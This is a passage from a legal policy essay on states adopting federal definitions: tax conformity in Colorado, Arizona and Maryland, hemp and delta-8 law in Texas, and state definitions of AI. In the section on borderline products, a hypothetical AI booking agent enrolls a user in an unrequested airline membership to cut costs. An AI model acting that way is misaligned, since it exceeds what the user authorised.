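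Other bills closed business tax exemptions and raised money by selling tax credits (Wilson 2025, *Colorado Lawmakers Wrap Up Special Session*). Legislators did not cut spending themselves. In December the state still expected to lose more than $1 billion over two years and miss its reserve target, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Slowdown Season*.

Colorado's legislature could therefore still refuse federal changes, and it refused some within eight weeks. But it had to do so in an emergency session, when the budget was already in deficit and most of the federal deductions were already part of state law.

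### Arizona: a year's taxes under rules not yet passed

Arizona's tax law referred to the federal code as of January 1, 2025, so the July law changed nothing there at first. The legislature usually moves the date forward each year. Arizona Agenda, a political newsletter, calls this "usually a procedural task", although legislators had a similar fight in 2019 over the federal tax law of 2017.

This time, the state's revenue department estimated that the annual bill's date change alone would cost $369.88 million in fiscal year 2026, $144.57 million in 2027 and $154.28 million in 2028, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2785/S.B. 1638*. Because Arizona starts from adjusted gross income, moving the date would not bring in every new federal deduction, so the bill had to add the deductions for tips, overtime, seniors and car loans separately.

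Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, and the Republicans who control the legislature each opened the 2026 session with a plan to adopt part of the federal law. Hobbs vetoed the first Republican bill. The Republicans then sent her a bill adopting all the federal changes, as Axios' *Capitol roundup* (2026) reports, and she vetoed it on February 12. By then people were filing their 2025 returns, and the revenue department had issued tax forms that assumed the state would adopt all the changes. Bloomberg Tax's *Arizona Tax Law Conformity Standoff Sows Filing-Season Confusion* (2026) reported that about a third of the state's 3 million individual filers might have to amend their returns if that assumption proved wrong.

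Hobbs signed a compromise on June 13, 2026, eleven months after the federal law and nearly two months after the filing deadline. The act, summarised in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 4168*, moved the state's conformity date to January 1, 2026. It accepted the federal changes in full for 2025 to spare people from refiling, according to *Hobbs signs $18.3B Arizona budget, calling Trump-conforming tax cuts a ‘historic’ win* (Sievers, 2026). From 2026, Arizona departs from the federal code in several places. Companies must add back the new factory deduction, and people who itemize may deduct no more than $10,000 in state and local taxes, while the federal limit rose to about $40,000. The package cuts taxes by $1.4 billion over three years.

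The fixed date gave Arizona's politicians a real choice about 2026 and later years. They had little choice about 2025, because up to a million people would have had to amend their returns if the state had reversed the assumption on its tax forms. That assumption was an official's guess about what the legislature would do, yet it became nearly as binding as a dynamic reference, and it gave taxpayers less certainty than Colorado's had.

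### New York's written permission

New York's constitution settles whether the legislature may follow future federal tax law. Article III, section 22 (New York State Senate, *Tax laws to state tax and object distinctly; exception*, 2014) begins by requiring every tax law to state the tax and what it applies to; a reference to another law is not enough.

The second paragraph makes an exception for income tax, letting the legislature follow federal laws "as the same may be or become effective at any time". That plainly covers amendments Congress has yet to pass, so a New York taxpayer would be very unlikely to succeed in arguing that a dynamic reference gives away the legislature's power. The same sentence lets the legislature make exceptions and modifications to the federal provisions, so it has the authority to decouple.

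Section 22 allows automatic updating but includes no guidance on when the legislature should use it. New York's legislators have to watch Congress as closely as Colorado's do, and the constitution gives them no extra time to react.

### Maryland's five-million-dollar trigger

Maryland's income tax follows the federal code automatically, but usually with a delay. Under the Maryland Code's *Effect of amendment of Internal Revenue Code; report by Comptroller*, a federal amendment generally does not affect Maryland taxable income for the year in which Congress passes it or for any earlier year. Small changes take effect at once. The comptroller, the state's elected chief tax collector, must report on each federal change within 60 days.

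The Maryland Bureau of Revenue Estimates' *60-day Report* (2025) applied the rule to the July law. The bureau checked whether each provision affected federal adjusted gross income or federal taxable income, and whether it would raise or lower state revenue by at least $5 million in fiscal year 2026, which ran from July 2025 through June 2026. If a provision met both conditions, Maryland would ignore it for 2025 and earlier tax years, then accept it from 2026 unless the legislature passed a law to refuse it.

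Congress loosened the federal limit on how much interest a business can deduct, for example. The bureau estimated that this would reduce Maryland's revenue for tax year 2025 by $27.7 million, far above the threshold, so the old limit stayed in force on 2025 state returns. The looser limit applies from tax year 2026. Because fiscal year 2026 includes part of that tax year, the state still expected to lose $7.4 million in fiscal 2026 and $24.1 million the next year.

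Three provisions met the test. The table shows the corporate tax losses the bureau expected from them even after the delay. It also includes a fourth provision, which did not trigger the delay.

| Federal change | Delayed for 2025? | Loss in fiscal 2026 | Loss in fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deduction of research costs | Yes | $28.8 million | $85.8 million |
| Immediate deduction of new factories | Yes | $29.3 million | $98.5 million |
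| Looser limit on business interest | Yes | $7.4 million | $24.1 million |
| Immediate deduction of equipment, for manufacturers | No | $12.2 million | $10.3 million |

The three delayed provisions would still cost $65.5 million in fiscal 2026 and $208.4 million in fiscal 2027. The trigger therefore gives the state time and one year's revenue, and mainly protects a budget that legislators have already passed.

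Suppose a company spent $1 million on domestic research in 2025. It can deduct the whole amount on its federal return, but Maryland still applies the earlier federal rule, which spread such costs over five years and allowed a deduction of at most $200,000 in the first. The company must therefore add at least $800,000 back to its income on its Maryland return. It can deduct that amount in later years, so the difference mostly affects when it pays state tax.

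The equipment deduction in the last row exceeded $5 million but took effect anyway. The bureau does not explain why, but a 2017 state law deliberately gives manufacturers the federal treatment, and the trigger does not apply where another state law expressly provides otherwise.

Applying the rule exposed two weaknesses. The bureau could not estimate how the law's changes to the taxation of foreign profits would affect Maryland, so it called the impact indeterminate, and those changes took effect without delay. Legislators may most want time to study the provisions whose effects are hard to predict. The bureau also tested each provision separately, so twenty provisions costing $4 million each would all take effect immediately, at a combined cost of $80 million.

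The test did not apply to the new deduction for tips. Maryland starts from federal adjusted gross income, and the deduction is taken after that figure is calculated, so the bureau expected no effect on state revenue. If the IRS had treated the four new personal deductions as itemized deductions, the state would have lost about $90 million a year.

Massachusetts expected the federal law to cost it $664 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the Tax Policy Center. In June 2026 its governor signed a bill that adopts a similar rule for delaying future federal changes. The threshold is $20 million, averaged over three years, according to EY's *State and Local Tax Weekly for June 5 and June 13* (2026).

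### How much uniformity is left

No state conforms completely to the federal code, according to CSG Midwest. Illinois and Michigan normally follow federal changes automatically, but both passed laws refusing the new factory deduction. Indiana, Ohio and Minnesota moved their fixed dates forward in 2026 to three different dates, January 1, March 5 and May 1, and each left out different provisions. By May 2026, 19 of the 41 states that tax wages had adopted the federal tips deduction, 21 had declined it and Georgia had adopted part of it, according to Ballotpedia's *Nineteen states have conformed to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act’s No* (2026). Some states that normally follow federal changes automatically had declined the deduction, and some with a fixed date had adopted it.

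Even so, the states still share the federal definitions. A Michigan accountant and an Ohio accountant begin with the same federal figures and terms and can consult the same federal rulings. Their states differ on a limited list of provisions, and each difference appears as a line to add or subtract. This is why the Tax Foundation (2025), a research group, advises states to decouple from particular provisions rather than stop updating to the current code.

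Texas has not updated the federal code date in its business tax, so a company must use the 2007 code wherever a Texas statute or rule cites the code, and current federal rules elsewhere. In EY's example, a business follows the 2025 law when it depreciates equipment as part of its cost of goods, and the 2007 code when it writes off intangible assets.

Carl Davis, the research director of ITEP, still prefers a fixed date, because legislators then have to vote before a federal change becomes state law. Arizona's experience weakens his case when Congress changes rules in the middle of a tax year, but supports it in ordinary years, when the annual bill is routine and legislators can read what they are adopting. Maryland's rule has much of the benefit of both methods, but it requires an estimate that officials can't always make.

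All of these arrangements depend on a state's power to reject federal tax changes. The District of Columbia decoupled from much of the July law, but Congress and the president nullified that decision in February 2026, according to RSM's *State corporate income tax law changes first quarter 2026*. States do not face that kind of override when they change their own tax bases, because they are not subject to Congress in the way the District is.

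They also depend on people paying attention every year. Legislators watch the federal tax code because a change can unbalance a budget within weeks, and their staff estimate how much each provision will affect revenue. They would get no such warning about a state AI law that follows the federal AI definition, because amending that definition would not change any revenue forecast. It is hard to say what threshold in an AI law would correspond to Maryland's $5 million.

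## Hemp and drug schedules: when a federal change alters a state crime

State drug laws borrow federal definitions, so a shopkeeper who misses a federal change can commit a crime by selling something that was legal the day before. In tax law, the usual remedy for missing a federal change that the state follows is an amended return. The risk to shopkeepers is current because Congress has rewritten its definition of hemp, and most of the new text takes effect on December 11, 2026.

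Hemp and marijuana are the same species of plant. The law separates them by how much THC (tetrahydrocannabinol) they contain, the compound that makes marijuana users high. Federal and state law historically treated every part of the plant as marijuana, whatever its THC content, as the Supreme Court of Texas recounted in *Texas Department of State Health Services v. Sky Marketing Corp* (2026). Both put the plant in Schedule I, the most restricted of the five lists that drug laws use to classify controlled substances.

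### The 2018 definition and how Texas used it

The Agriculture Improvement Act of 2018 took hemp out of the federal definition of marijuana. It defines hemp, at 7 U.S.C. 1639o, as the cannabis plant and any part of it, including "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers, acids, salts, and salts of isomers", as long as delta-9 THC, the main form of THC in marijuana, makes up no more than 0.3% of the dry weight.

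This wording let manufacturers sell intoxicating products as hemp. The limit is a percentage, so a heavier product may contain more THC. A gummy with a dry weight of 4 grams could hold up to 12 milligrams of delta-9, more than twice the dose in the 5-milligram gummies that some gas stations sell. The limit also doesn't cover any other form of THC. The plant makes only traces of one such form, delta-8, but manufacturers can produce it in quantity from CBD (cannabidiol), a hemp compound that does not intoxicate.

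States have their own drug laws, so the federal change did not by itself make hemp legal under state law. In 2019, the Texas legislature copied the federal definition nearly word for word into the state's agriculture code and removed hemp, and the THC in hemp, from the state's controlled substances.

The state health commissioner, who keeps the Texas drug schedules, at first used a cross-reference instead. The schedule exempted THC in hemp as defined in "Section 297A(1) of the Agricultural Marketing Act of 1946", codified at 7 U.S.C. 1639o(1). In 2021 the commissioner replaced that citation with one to the Texas agriculture code. The change made little difference at the time because the two definitions were almost identical, but it matters now because Congress has since rewritten the federal one.

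### The narrower definition of 2025

Congress passed the new definition of hemp in November 2025, in the package that ended a government shutdown. Reed (2026) sets out the main tests in *THC ban takes effect in days*. The 0.3% limit applies to total THC, including THCA, an acid in the plant that can turn into THC when heated. A container of a finished product may hold no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects. The definition also excludes products containing cannabinoids that the plant cannot make, or that it can make but were manufactured outside it.

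The container limit will remove most intoxicating products. A single 5-milligram gummy contains 12.5 times the limit, and a bag of ten contains 125 times the limit because it applies to the whole bag.

Congress gave the industry a year to adjust, until November 12, 2026. On September 2, President Trump signed a bill that moved most of the restrictions to December 11 (Hasse 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). Angell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Bill To Delay Hemp THC Product Ban* that the delay was meant to give lawmakers time to write regulations instead. Only the exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce took effect in November.

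Snider (2026) reported in *THC gummies and drinks are days away from a federal ban* that, as of December 5, the remaining restrictions were still due to begin on December 11 unless Congress intervened. Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on November 17 to raise the THC limit to 1% and regulate sales, with a minimum age of 21 and mandatory testing. Angell (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations* that by December 4 two senators, apparently the same pair, had substantially rewritten their bill in the hope of attaching it to a funding law. Government funding also runs out on December 11. Fourteen Republican senators had urged Trump to oppose any further delay.

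If a state follows the federal text, its criminal law may therefore depend on a spending negotiation in Washington. If Congress cancels the restrictions a week after they begin, the state's law would change twice in a week without a vote by its legislature.

### The same gummy in two states

A change to the federal definition of hemp can alter a state drug crime if the state's drug schedule still exempts hemp by citing the federal provision, as Texas's did before 2021, and its courts read that citation as including later amendments. Texas, by contrast, still has the 2018 federal wording copied into its agriculture code.

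| Product on the shelf from December 11 | State that follows the federal text | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Gummy with 5 mg of delta-9, under 0.3% by dry weight | No longer hemp, so a controlled substance | Still hemp under state law |
| Gummy with manufactured delta-8 | No longer hemp, so a controlled substance | Schedule I under the state's own schedule |
| CBD oil within the new THC limits | Hemp | Hemp |

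In the first state, both the local district attorney and federal prosecutors can charge a shopkeeper who keeps selling the delta-9 gummies. In Texas, the same sale breaks only federal law, since state law still treats the gummy as hemp. State and local police make most drug arrests, so the form of the clause may largely determine how likely the shopkeeper is to be arrested. Reed notes that the federal law has no extra grace period for stock already in stores.

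Federal prosecutors can still act in Texas, and a state's permission is no defense to a federal charge. Minnesota's cannabis regulator has likewise told businesses that the federal change leaves the state's law on low-dose hemp drinks and edibles intact, but warned that many of those products will violate federal law. Its director, Eric Taubel, expected the products to remain available, but from fewer retailers, and said in July that the Trump administration had not told states how it would enforce the ban.

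García (2026), in *Washington Is About to Ban Most Hemp THC*, counts sixteen states where hemp THC stays legal under state law after December 11. Most of them have not legalized marijuana, so they would allow open sales of hemp gummies while still prosecuting people for marijuana. This result is odd, but their legislatures can end it at any time.

If the reference to the federal definition has no date, the shopkeeper in the first state can argue that it adopted the 2018 wording without later amendments, under the traditional rule for references to a specific statute. The argument is stronger in a criminal case, because judges commonly resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If the court agreed, the state would have the same hemp definition as Texas, but no one reading its statutes could know that before the ruling.

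### The drug schedule cases of the 1970s

State courts considered a similar question when federal officials began adding new drugs to the federal schedules. Many states had adopted a model drug act under which a federal change entered the state's schedules automatically unless a state agency objected. In Washington, if the pharmacy board did not object, possessing the drug without a prescription became illegal under state law.

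In *State v. Dougall* (1977), the Washington Supreme Court held this procedure unconstitutional where the board's silence turned a future federal change into state law. West Virginia's highest court had reached a similar conclusion in *State v. Grinstead* (1974), rejecting the part of the state's drug act that adopted future federal changes. Both courts treated the clause as a transfer of the legislature's power. Neither thought the possibility of an objection was enough to save it, which makes it difficult to argue that review by a state official cures the problem.

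The Washington court was also concerned about notice, because a resident would have had to follow the Federal Register, the daily journal of federal rules, to learn that possessing a drug had become a crime. Due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts apply this requirement more strictly to crimes than to business regulation because a conviction can take away someone's liberty and because ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. Arizona's taxpayers could have corrected their returns if the legislature had rejected the federal changes, but a state cannot undo six months that someone has already spent in jail.

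Several of the leading decisions against adopting future federal law arose from criminal statutes, including California's tuna limit, Arizona's welfare fraud law and New York's law on coal prices. The judges wrote mostly about legislative power, but they were probably less willing to accept these statutes because people could be punished for breaking a rule that no state legislator had approved.

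The notice argument is weaker than it was in 1977, since anyone can now read the Federal Register online. The new hemp limits also had a year of press coverage, so a retailer who sells THC gummies would struggle to claim ignorance of them. But a customer with an old jar of CBD gummies is unlikely to know whether it holds more than 0.4 milligrams of THC. Reed warns that possessing a product that no longer counts as hemp could carry federal criminal penalties, and in a state that follows the federal text, it could become a state crime as well. A copied definition gives that customer the best notice, because the governing text is in the state's own code.

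### Texas and the power to object

Texas law contains an automatic clause much like Washington's. When federal law adds, reschedules or removes a controlled substance and the health commissioner receives notice, the commissioner must make the same change to the Texas schedules or object within a set period. A commissioner who objects must publish the reasons, give interested parties a hearing and then publish a decision, which is "final unless altered by statute".

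The commissioner can also change the schedules without a federal prompt, but must hold a public hearing in Austin, weigh eight factors, make findings on them and obtain the approval of the executive commissioner, a more senior official. Either way, the commissioner may not add a substance that the legislature has removed.

In August 2020 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued a rule that adjusted the federal schedules to match the 2018 hemp law and confirmed that hemp extracts with less than 0.3% THC were no longer controlled. The Texas commissioner objected to the new federal definitions to the extent that they allowed any THC other than delta-9. The commissioner's department posted the objection on its website in September and held a hearing in October, which drew no comments. In January 2021 the commissioner made the objection final and then rewrote two definitions in the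 Texas schedule so that they exempted only delta-9 THC in hemp, up to 0.3%.

Delta-8 businesses had not expected this. Sky Marketing, which sells delta-8 as Hometown Hero, applied for a state hemp license in September 2020. The department issued it in September 2021, and a month later announced on its website that delta-8 in any concentration was a Schedule I substance. Sky Marketing says it pulled products, destroyed stock, dismissed much of its staff and lost at least half its revenue. It sued along with other businesses and consumers, and a trial judge issued an injunction that kept delta-8 on sale in Texas for more than four years. A court of appeals upheld the injunction in 2023.

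The Supreme Court of Texas reversed on May 1, 2026. It rejected the businesses' arguments that the DEA's rule was not the kind of federal change that allows an objection, that the objection was improper, and that the objection gave the commissioner no power to rewrite the schedule. The court held that the commissioner could reasonably treat the federal rule as a change to a controlled substance, and that the power to object included the power to amend the Texas definitions to match the objection. The justices said they had no jurisdiction to decide whether the objection was wise or well founded, because the legislature had reserved that question for itself.

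The businesses' best argument was that the 2019 Texas law had already legalized delta-8, since it limited only delta-9 and included "all derivatives" of the plant. Justice Evan Young's opinion called this view "plausible" and rooted in the text, but the court decided that the exemption covered only THC as it naturally occurs in the plant. It reasoned that legislators who wanted to legalize a potent manufactured drug would have done so clearly, especially after giving the commissioner wide discretion over the schedules.

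The ruling also shows that a state court may read a copied definition differently from the federal original. Reed describes delta-8 products as losing their federal status as hemp in late 2026, which assumes that the 2018 wording covered them. The Texas court read nearly identical wording as never having covered them. The Texas and federal definitions of hemp were almost the same between 2019 and 2026, but a seller in Texas who relied on the federal understanding would have been wrong.

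The Texas dispute also complicates the argument that state review is a safeguard. An identifiable Texas official considered the federal change, published reasons and invited comments, whereas Washington's board stayed silent in the 1970s. But the official then used an objection to a federal relaxation to write a stricter state rule, without the findings and approval that the longer procedure requires, and no court may review the merits of that choice. Jim Rossi's argument for dynamic references relied on state courts as well as state agencies. Texas has agency review but leaves correction to the legislature, which by the court's count has directly scheduled a substance only twice in about twenty years.

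### What Texas police and courts have done since

The commissioner's schedules are civil and determine whether a company can keep its license and whether it owes penalties. The legislature writes the separate Penalty Groups, which set criminal punishments. The health department cannot prosecute anyone, but before the ruling, law enforcement sent a business similar to Sky Marketing a letter threatening criminal charges over delta-8.

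The justices decided only that the 2019 law had not taken away the commissioner's discretion over manufactured delta-8. Low-dose delta-9 products stayed legal in Texas after the ruling. The state prosecutors' association, TDCAA (2026), therefore overstated the decision when it told its members that the law "did not legalize products" with a delta-9 concentration under 0.3%.

On May 15 the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) suspended the trial judge's injunction, effective May 28, and gave the businesses more time to ask for a rehearing. The health department reissued its ban, effective July 31, and Austin police announced that possession of delta-8 would be a felony (Bernier, 2026, *Texas will ban Delta-8 on July 31*). Cannabis experts said that possession can bring 180 days to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, and they expected the ban to remove more than half of the THC products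 in Texas stores (Simpson, 2026, *Delta-8 among products banned as Texas THC suit continues*).

Two hemp retailers and a distributor then sued the health department, the attorney general, and the district attorney and sheriff of Galveston County in federal court, arguing that the 2018 federal law displaced the Texas ban. On August 9 US District Judge Jeffrey Brown refused to block the ban immediately, because the businesses had not shown that it would do them irreparable harm. He left their request for a longer-lasting injunction pending. Their lawyer, Andrea Steel, said the state had told the judge that the businesses faced no concrete, imminent threat of enforcement. Austin police had recently described possession as a felony, so Texans could reasonably have been confused.

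The federal suit may lose much of its force on December 11, when delta-8 products lose the federal hemp protection on which its preemption claim depends. Law360's *Texas Hemp Cos. Bring New Challenge To Delta-8 Rules* reports that a group of hemp companies brought a new challenge in state court after the Supreme Court's decision. In late August, a Travis County judge was considering whether to suspend the ban.

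A separate dispute concerns the department's hemp shop rules, which raise fees and limit sales of THCA flower, the smokable form of hemp. An appeals court let the rules take effect again in June (Bernier, 2026, *Texas rule targeting smokable hemp is back in effect*). In November the court cancelled oral arguments, which leaves the case to three newly elected justices, according to Leggio (2026) in *Texas appeals court cancels oral arguments in hemp rules case*.

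The commissioner may soon have to use the objection procedure again. If the new federal definition makes delta-9 gummies a federally controlled substance, the automatic clause appears to require Texas to control them too unless the commissioner objects. But in 2019 the legislature removed the THC in hemp from the state's controlled substances, using its own copy of the 2018 definition, and the commissioner may not restore a substance the legislature removed. The copied definition will therefore probably prevail, keeping the gummies legal under Texas law until the legislature changes it.

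## The federal definition of AI in state statutes

State legislators who want to use a federal definition of AI have mostly copied its words into their own statutes, as Texas did with the federal definition of hemp. Enacted cross-references to 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) are hard to find. Congress has defined AI twice, in texts with little in common, and neither contains anything as definite as hemp's 0.3% THC limit. A drafter who leaves out one sentence when copying can bring ordinary office software under a state AI law, probably without meaning to.

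### The two federal texts and the OECD's

Congress first defined AI in 2018, in section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, reprint the text in a handbook for legislative drafters that the policy group Aspen Digital published. Under the 2018 defence definition, AI "includes" five things:

1. a system that performs tasks in "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learns from data and improves
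2. a system, whether software, hardware or something else, that handles tasks calling for "human-like" abilities, such as perceiving, planning, communicating or acting physically
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task"
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals

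A system that fits any one of the five items counts as AI. Mark Dalton, who analyses this definition in the handbook, thinks its breadth suited the Department of Defense, which wanted one senior official to oversee many kinds of projects. He also warns that the fourth item could cover basic statistical models and rule-based software. Counting too many projects as AI does the department little harm, but it is a more serious problem when a state copies the list into a law that imposes fines.

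The federal definition of AI comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Its first sentence describes a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Its second sentence describes how such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and apply "model inference" to arrive at options.

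Lawyers can disagree about whether the second sentence sets three further conditions that a system has to meet or only describes AI systems in general. If it only describes them, the first sentence alone determines what counts as AI.

That first sentence follows almost word for word a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted in May 2019. The OECD revised its text in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. It added "content" to the list of outputs, replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", and changed the main verb, so that an AI system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". In the handbook, Margaret Mitchell calls the new phrasing "stunningly unclear", partly because "infer" suggests to most readers that the system thinks.

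| Definition | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs it lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, 2018 | Not required | Any of five things | None |
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Makes outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| Federal, 2020 | Human-defined | Makes outputs by perceiving, modelling and inferring | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

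Federal officials have not settled on one definition of AI. Six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump between 2023 and 2025 used the 2020 definition. But Nathan Walker, another contributor to the handbook, points out that the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 refers to the 2018 definition, as does M-25-21, the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use AI. Walker calls these references incorrect, though the 2018 definition is still law. According to Cavello and colleagues, drafters most often adopt the 2018 definition unchanged by reference. If a state law covered AI "as federal law defines it", a judge would have to decide which federal definition applied.

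### How state legislatures have used them

The National Conference of State Legislatures' *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Related Terms Definition Examples* (2024) collects definitions from fifteen states. None of them cites the federal definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The only entry that does is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also includes the text of the definition. The list gives only examples, so some state may have enacted a cross-reference that does not appear there.

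Mississippi's *House Bill 1723*, which went to the governor in 2026 with an effective date of July 1, copies the wording of the federal definition without citing it. The bill imposes no duty or penalty, so it has no effect until another Mississippi law uses the term it defines. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, follows the OECD's revised definition, as does the California definition that the law firm Orrick quotes in its *US AI Law Tracker*.

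| State law | Text it borrows | What the drafters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, campaign finance | Federal, 2020 | The system must do "all of the following", meaning the three steps |
| Maryland, procurement | Federal, 2020 | Joined both sentences into one list of conditions |
| Tennessee, Public Chapter 550 | Federal, 2020 | The system need only be "capable of" the three steps |
| Mississippi, House Bill 1723 | Federal, 2020 | Almost nothing |
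| Utah, three sections | Federal, 2020 | Kept only the first sentence, and in one section dropped the objectives too |
| Connecticut, three sections | Defence, 2018 | "Includes" became "means" |
| Colorado (2024) and Texas (2025) | OECD, 2023 | Left out the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness |
| California | OECD, 2023 | Added "engineered" systems and made autonomy part of the test |

No law in the table cites the federal statute, so the question of whether a citation is dated does not arise. Each definition stays as it is until the state legislature changes it, regardless of what Congress does or what happens to the 2026 order that gave AI a new name within the federal government.

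Several of the small changes in the right-hand column settle the question that Congress left open. Michigan's drafters made the three steps compulsory, so a program that only applies a formula is not AI under the state's definition. Utah's drafters deleted the steps, and the shortest definition in the state's commerce code covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition arguably includes a thermostat that controls when a furnace starts.

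A state that copies only the federal definition of AI also omits the related definitions in the same section. FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* includes a separate definition of machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence" that learns from data without explicit programming. If learning from data is one application of AI, then AI must include some systems that don't learn. This is a fairly good argument for reading the federal definition broadly, but a lawyer in Maryland or Tennessee could make it only by going back to the federal code. A cross-reference to paragraph (3) would have made the argument easier by directing the judge to the whole federal section.

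Some legislatures have written their own definitions. A 2024 Washington law limits AI to machine learning and related technologies that use data to "train statistical models". Indiana's definition covers technology that can simulate human learning, reasoning and deduction. The definition in New Mexico's campaign reporting law covers only systems that generate synthetic content. In July 2024, staff attorneys for the Wisconsin legislature reviewed several of these definitions for a committee they were advising and found no consensus on how to define AI for regulation (Larson, Koss and Ward, 2024, *Study Committee on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Wisconsin*).

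A state can also have more than one definition. In 2024 Tennessee passed one act with the federal wording and another that defines AI as models and systems that perform functions "generally associated with human intelligence". Texas uses the OECD's wording in its 2025 act, but an older section of its government code counts a system as AI only if it learns by analyzing how its earlier actions affected its environment. Vermont's definition is much the same as the one in that older section, except that a system "can also learn" but is not required to.

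The drafters of these acts were willing to cite federal law for other terms. Colorado's 2024 act exempted private clubs as described in Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, "as amended", a phrase that Ohio's supreme court read as covering only past amendments. Texas's act takes its definition of "financial institution" for voiceprint data from 15 U.S.C. 6809, without giving a date. Legislators seem comfortable with a cross-reference when the federal term is settled and incidental to the law, but they write out the term that decides what the law covers.

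### Oregon's order to start from federal terms

Of the states in the table, Oregon went furthest toward using federal AI terms. The Oregon Legislature's *HB 4153* (2024) created a fourteen-member task force to find AI definitions for future bills. The act required the members to start with the terms the US government uses and to recommend definitions that match those in federal rules "as closely as possible". Representative Daniel Nguyen, one of the act's sponsors, worried that there could be unintended consequences if legislators described AI without a standard vocabulary.

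The task force met nine times between June and December 2024. At the second meeting, the legislature's lawyers explained that an Oregon statute can refer to a federal definition, but that the reference would not pick up later federal changes. This matches the 1997 appeals decision that Oregon's interpretation act does not apply to references to outside law. It also leaves little reason to use a cross-reference in Oregon, because copying the definition gives the same result and readers don't have to look it up.

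As an alternative, members considered having a state agency keep the definitions current by rule, as Oregon agencies do for building codes, but they saw that no Oregon agency had the resources to do this for AI.

Staff and members of the Oregon Joint Task Force on Artificial Intelligence collected more than a dozen definitions of "artificial intelligence" from federal, state and other sources. The Oregon Legislature's working list marks only the federal text, as it appears in Biden's order, for the questionnaire that went to outside groups. But the task force's *Final Report and Recommendations* did not recommend that legislators adopt that text. It recommended a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, as the main federal resource, and included the OECD's and the European Union's definitions among the secondary resources.

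Although the legislature had told the body to align with federal terms, the rest of its advice urged caution about adopting another jurisdiction's definition, because those definitions change and differ. It advised legislators to define uses of AI rather than the technology, and to check first whether existing Oregon law already covers the problem without defining AI. It concluded that a bill may often need no definition of AI.

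### Three borderline products

Nearly all of these definitions cover chatbots, so the differences in wording matter mainly for borderline products, as three examples show. The comparison sets aside the scope of each law. Michigan's definition, for instance, applies only to campaign finance.

| Product | Defence, 2018 | Federal, 2020, as Michigan copied it | Utah's shortest version | OECD, 2023, as Colorado and Texas copied it |
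|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that ranks job applicants | Arguable | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Weather model built on physics equations | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| AI agent that sets its own sub-goals | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

An employer's spreadsheet might give each job applicant two points per year of experience and five for a degree, then highlight everyone above twenty. The spreadsheet makes recommendations that affect real people, which is all that Utah's shortest version of the definition requires. Michigan's version excludes it because the statute requires the system to build models through automated analysis, and a person designed this scoring model. Under the 2018 text, a lawyer could argue that ranking applicants is a cognitive task and that the formula approximates it.

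Under the OECD's revision, whether a formula counts as AI depends on whether it "infers". Two contributors to the Aspen handbook disagree about whether rule-based systems do. Mitchell writes that they do not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense. Rumman Chowdhury, who analyses Colorado's act, reads the word as covering rule-based software along with statistical and machine learning systems. Mitchell's reading fits the words better, since the staff worked out how to produce the score and the spreadsheet only does the arithmetic.

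Colorado's legislators were apparently less sure that the definition of AI excluded spreadsheets and calculators. Their 2024 act listed both among the technologies that were not "high-risk", which would hardly have been necessary if the definition already excluded them. The exclusion did not apply when the technology was a substantial factor in an employment decision, so it would not have helped this employer. Texas copied Colorado's definition without the list, so a Texas judge would not have the list as a clue to what the definition covers.

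A conventional weather forecasting program takes readings from instruments and satellites and applies equations for the motion and heat of the air. Mitchell uses it to show that the OECD's revised definition covers too much. The program turns inputs into predictions that influence the physical world when farmers use them to decide when to plant, yet few people would call it AI. The federal definition probably covers it too, because the program perceives the weather through instruments, automatically builds a model of the atmosphere and draws forecasts from it. Washington's 2024 definition excludes this program but could cover one that learned to forecast from past weather data.

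The main duties in Colorado's law applied only to systems that help make important decisions about people. A forecaster whose weather model met the definition of AI would therefore have had little to do to comply unless, for example, an insurer used its forecasts to set a household's premium.

The federal definition of AI refers to "human-defined" objectives, a phrase Walker thinks fails to account for AI agents, which are programs that take actions on a person's behalf. If a user tells an agent to book the cheapest trip to Denver, for example, the agent might sign the user up for an airline's trial membership because members pay less. The agent's developer might argue that the sign-up did not serve a human-defined objective because nobody asked for a membership, which would put it outside the federal definition. Walker would have Congress refer to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives".

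The developer's argument should probably fail even without that amendment. The federal text covers systems that *can* make decisions for human-defined objectives, and this one can, since it set out to book a trip. The text does not require every intermediate step to come from a person. Still, developers can make the argument in states that copied the federal words, whereas states that followed the OECD's revision have ruled it out by including "implicit" objectives. The 2018 text is the clearest on this point because its fifth item names software agents that achieve goals by planning and acting.

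### The same definition with different duties

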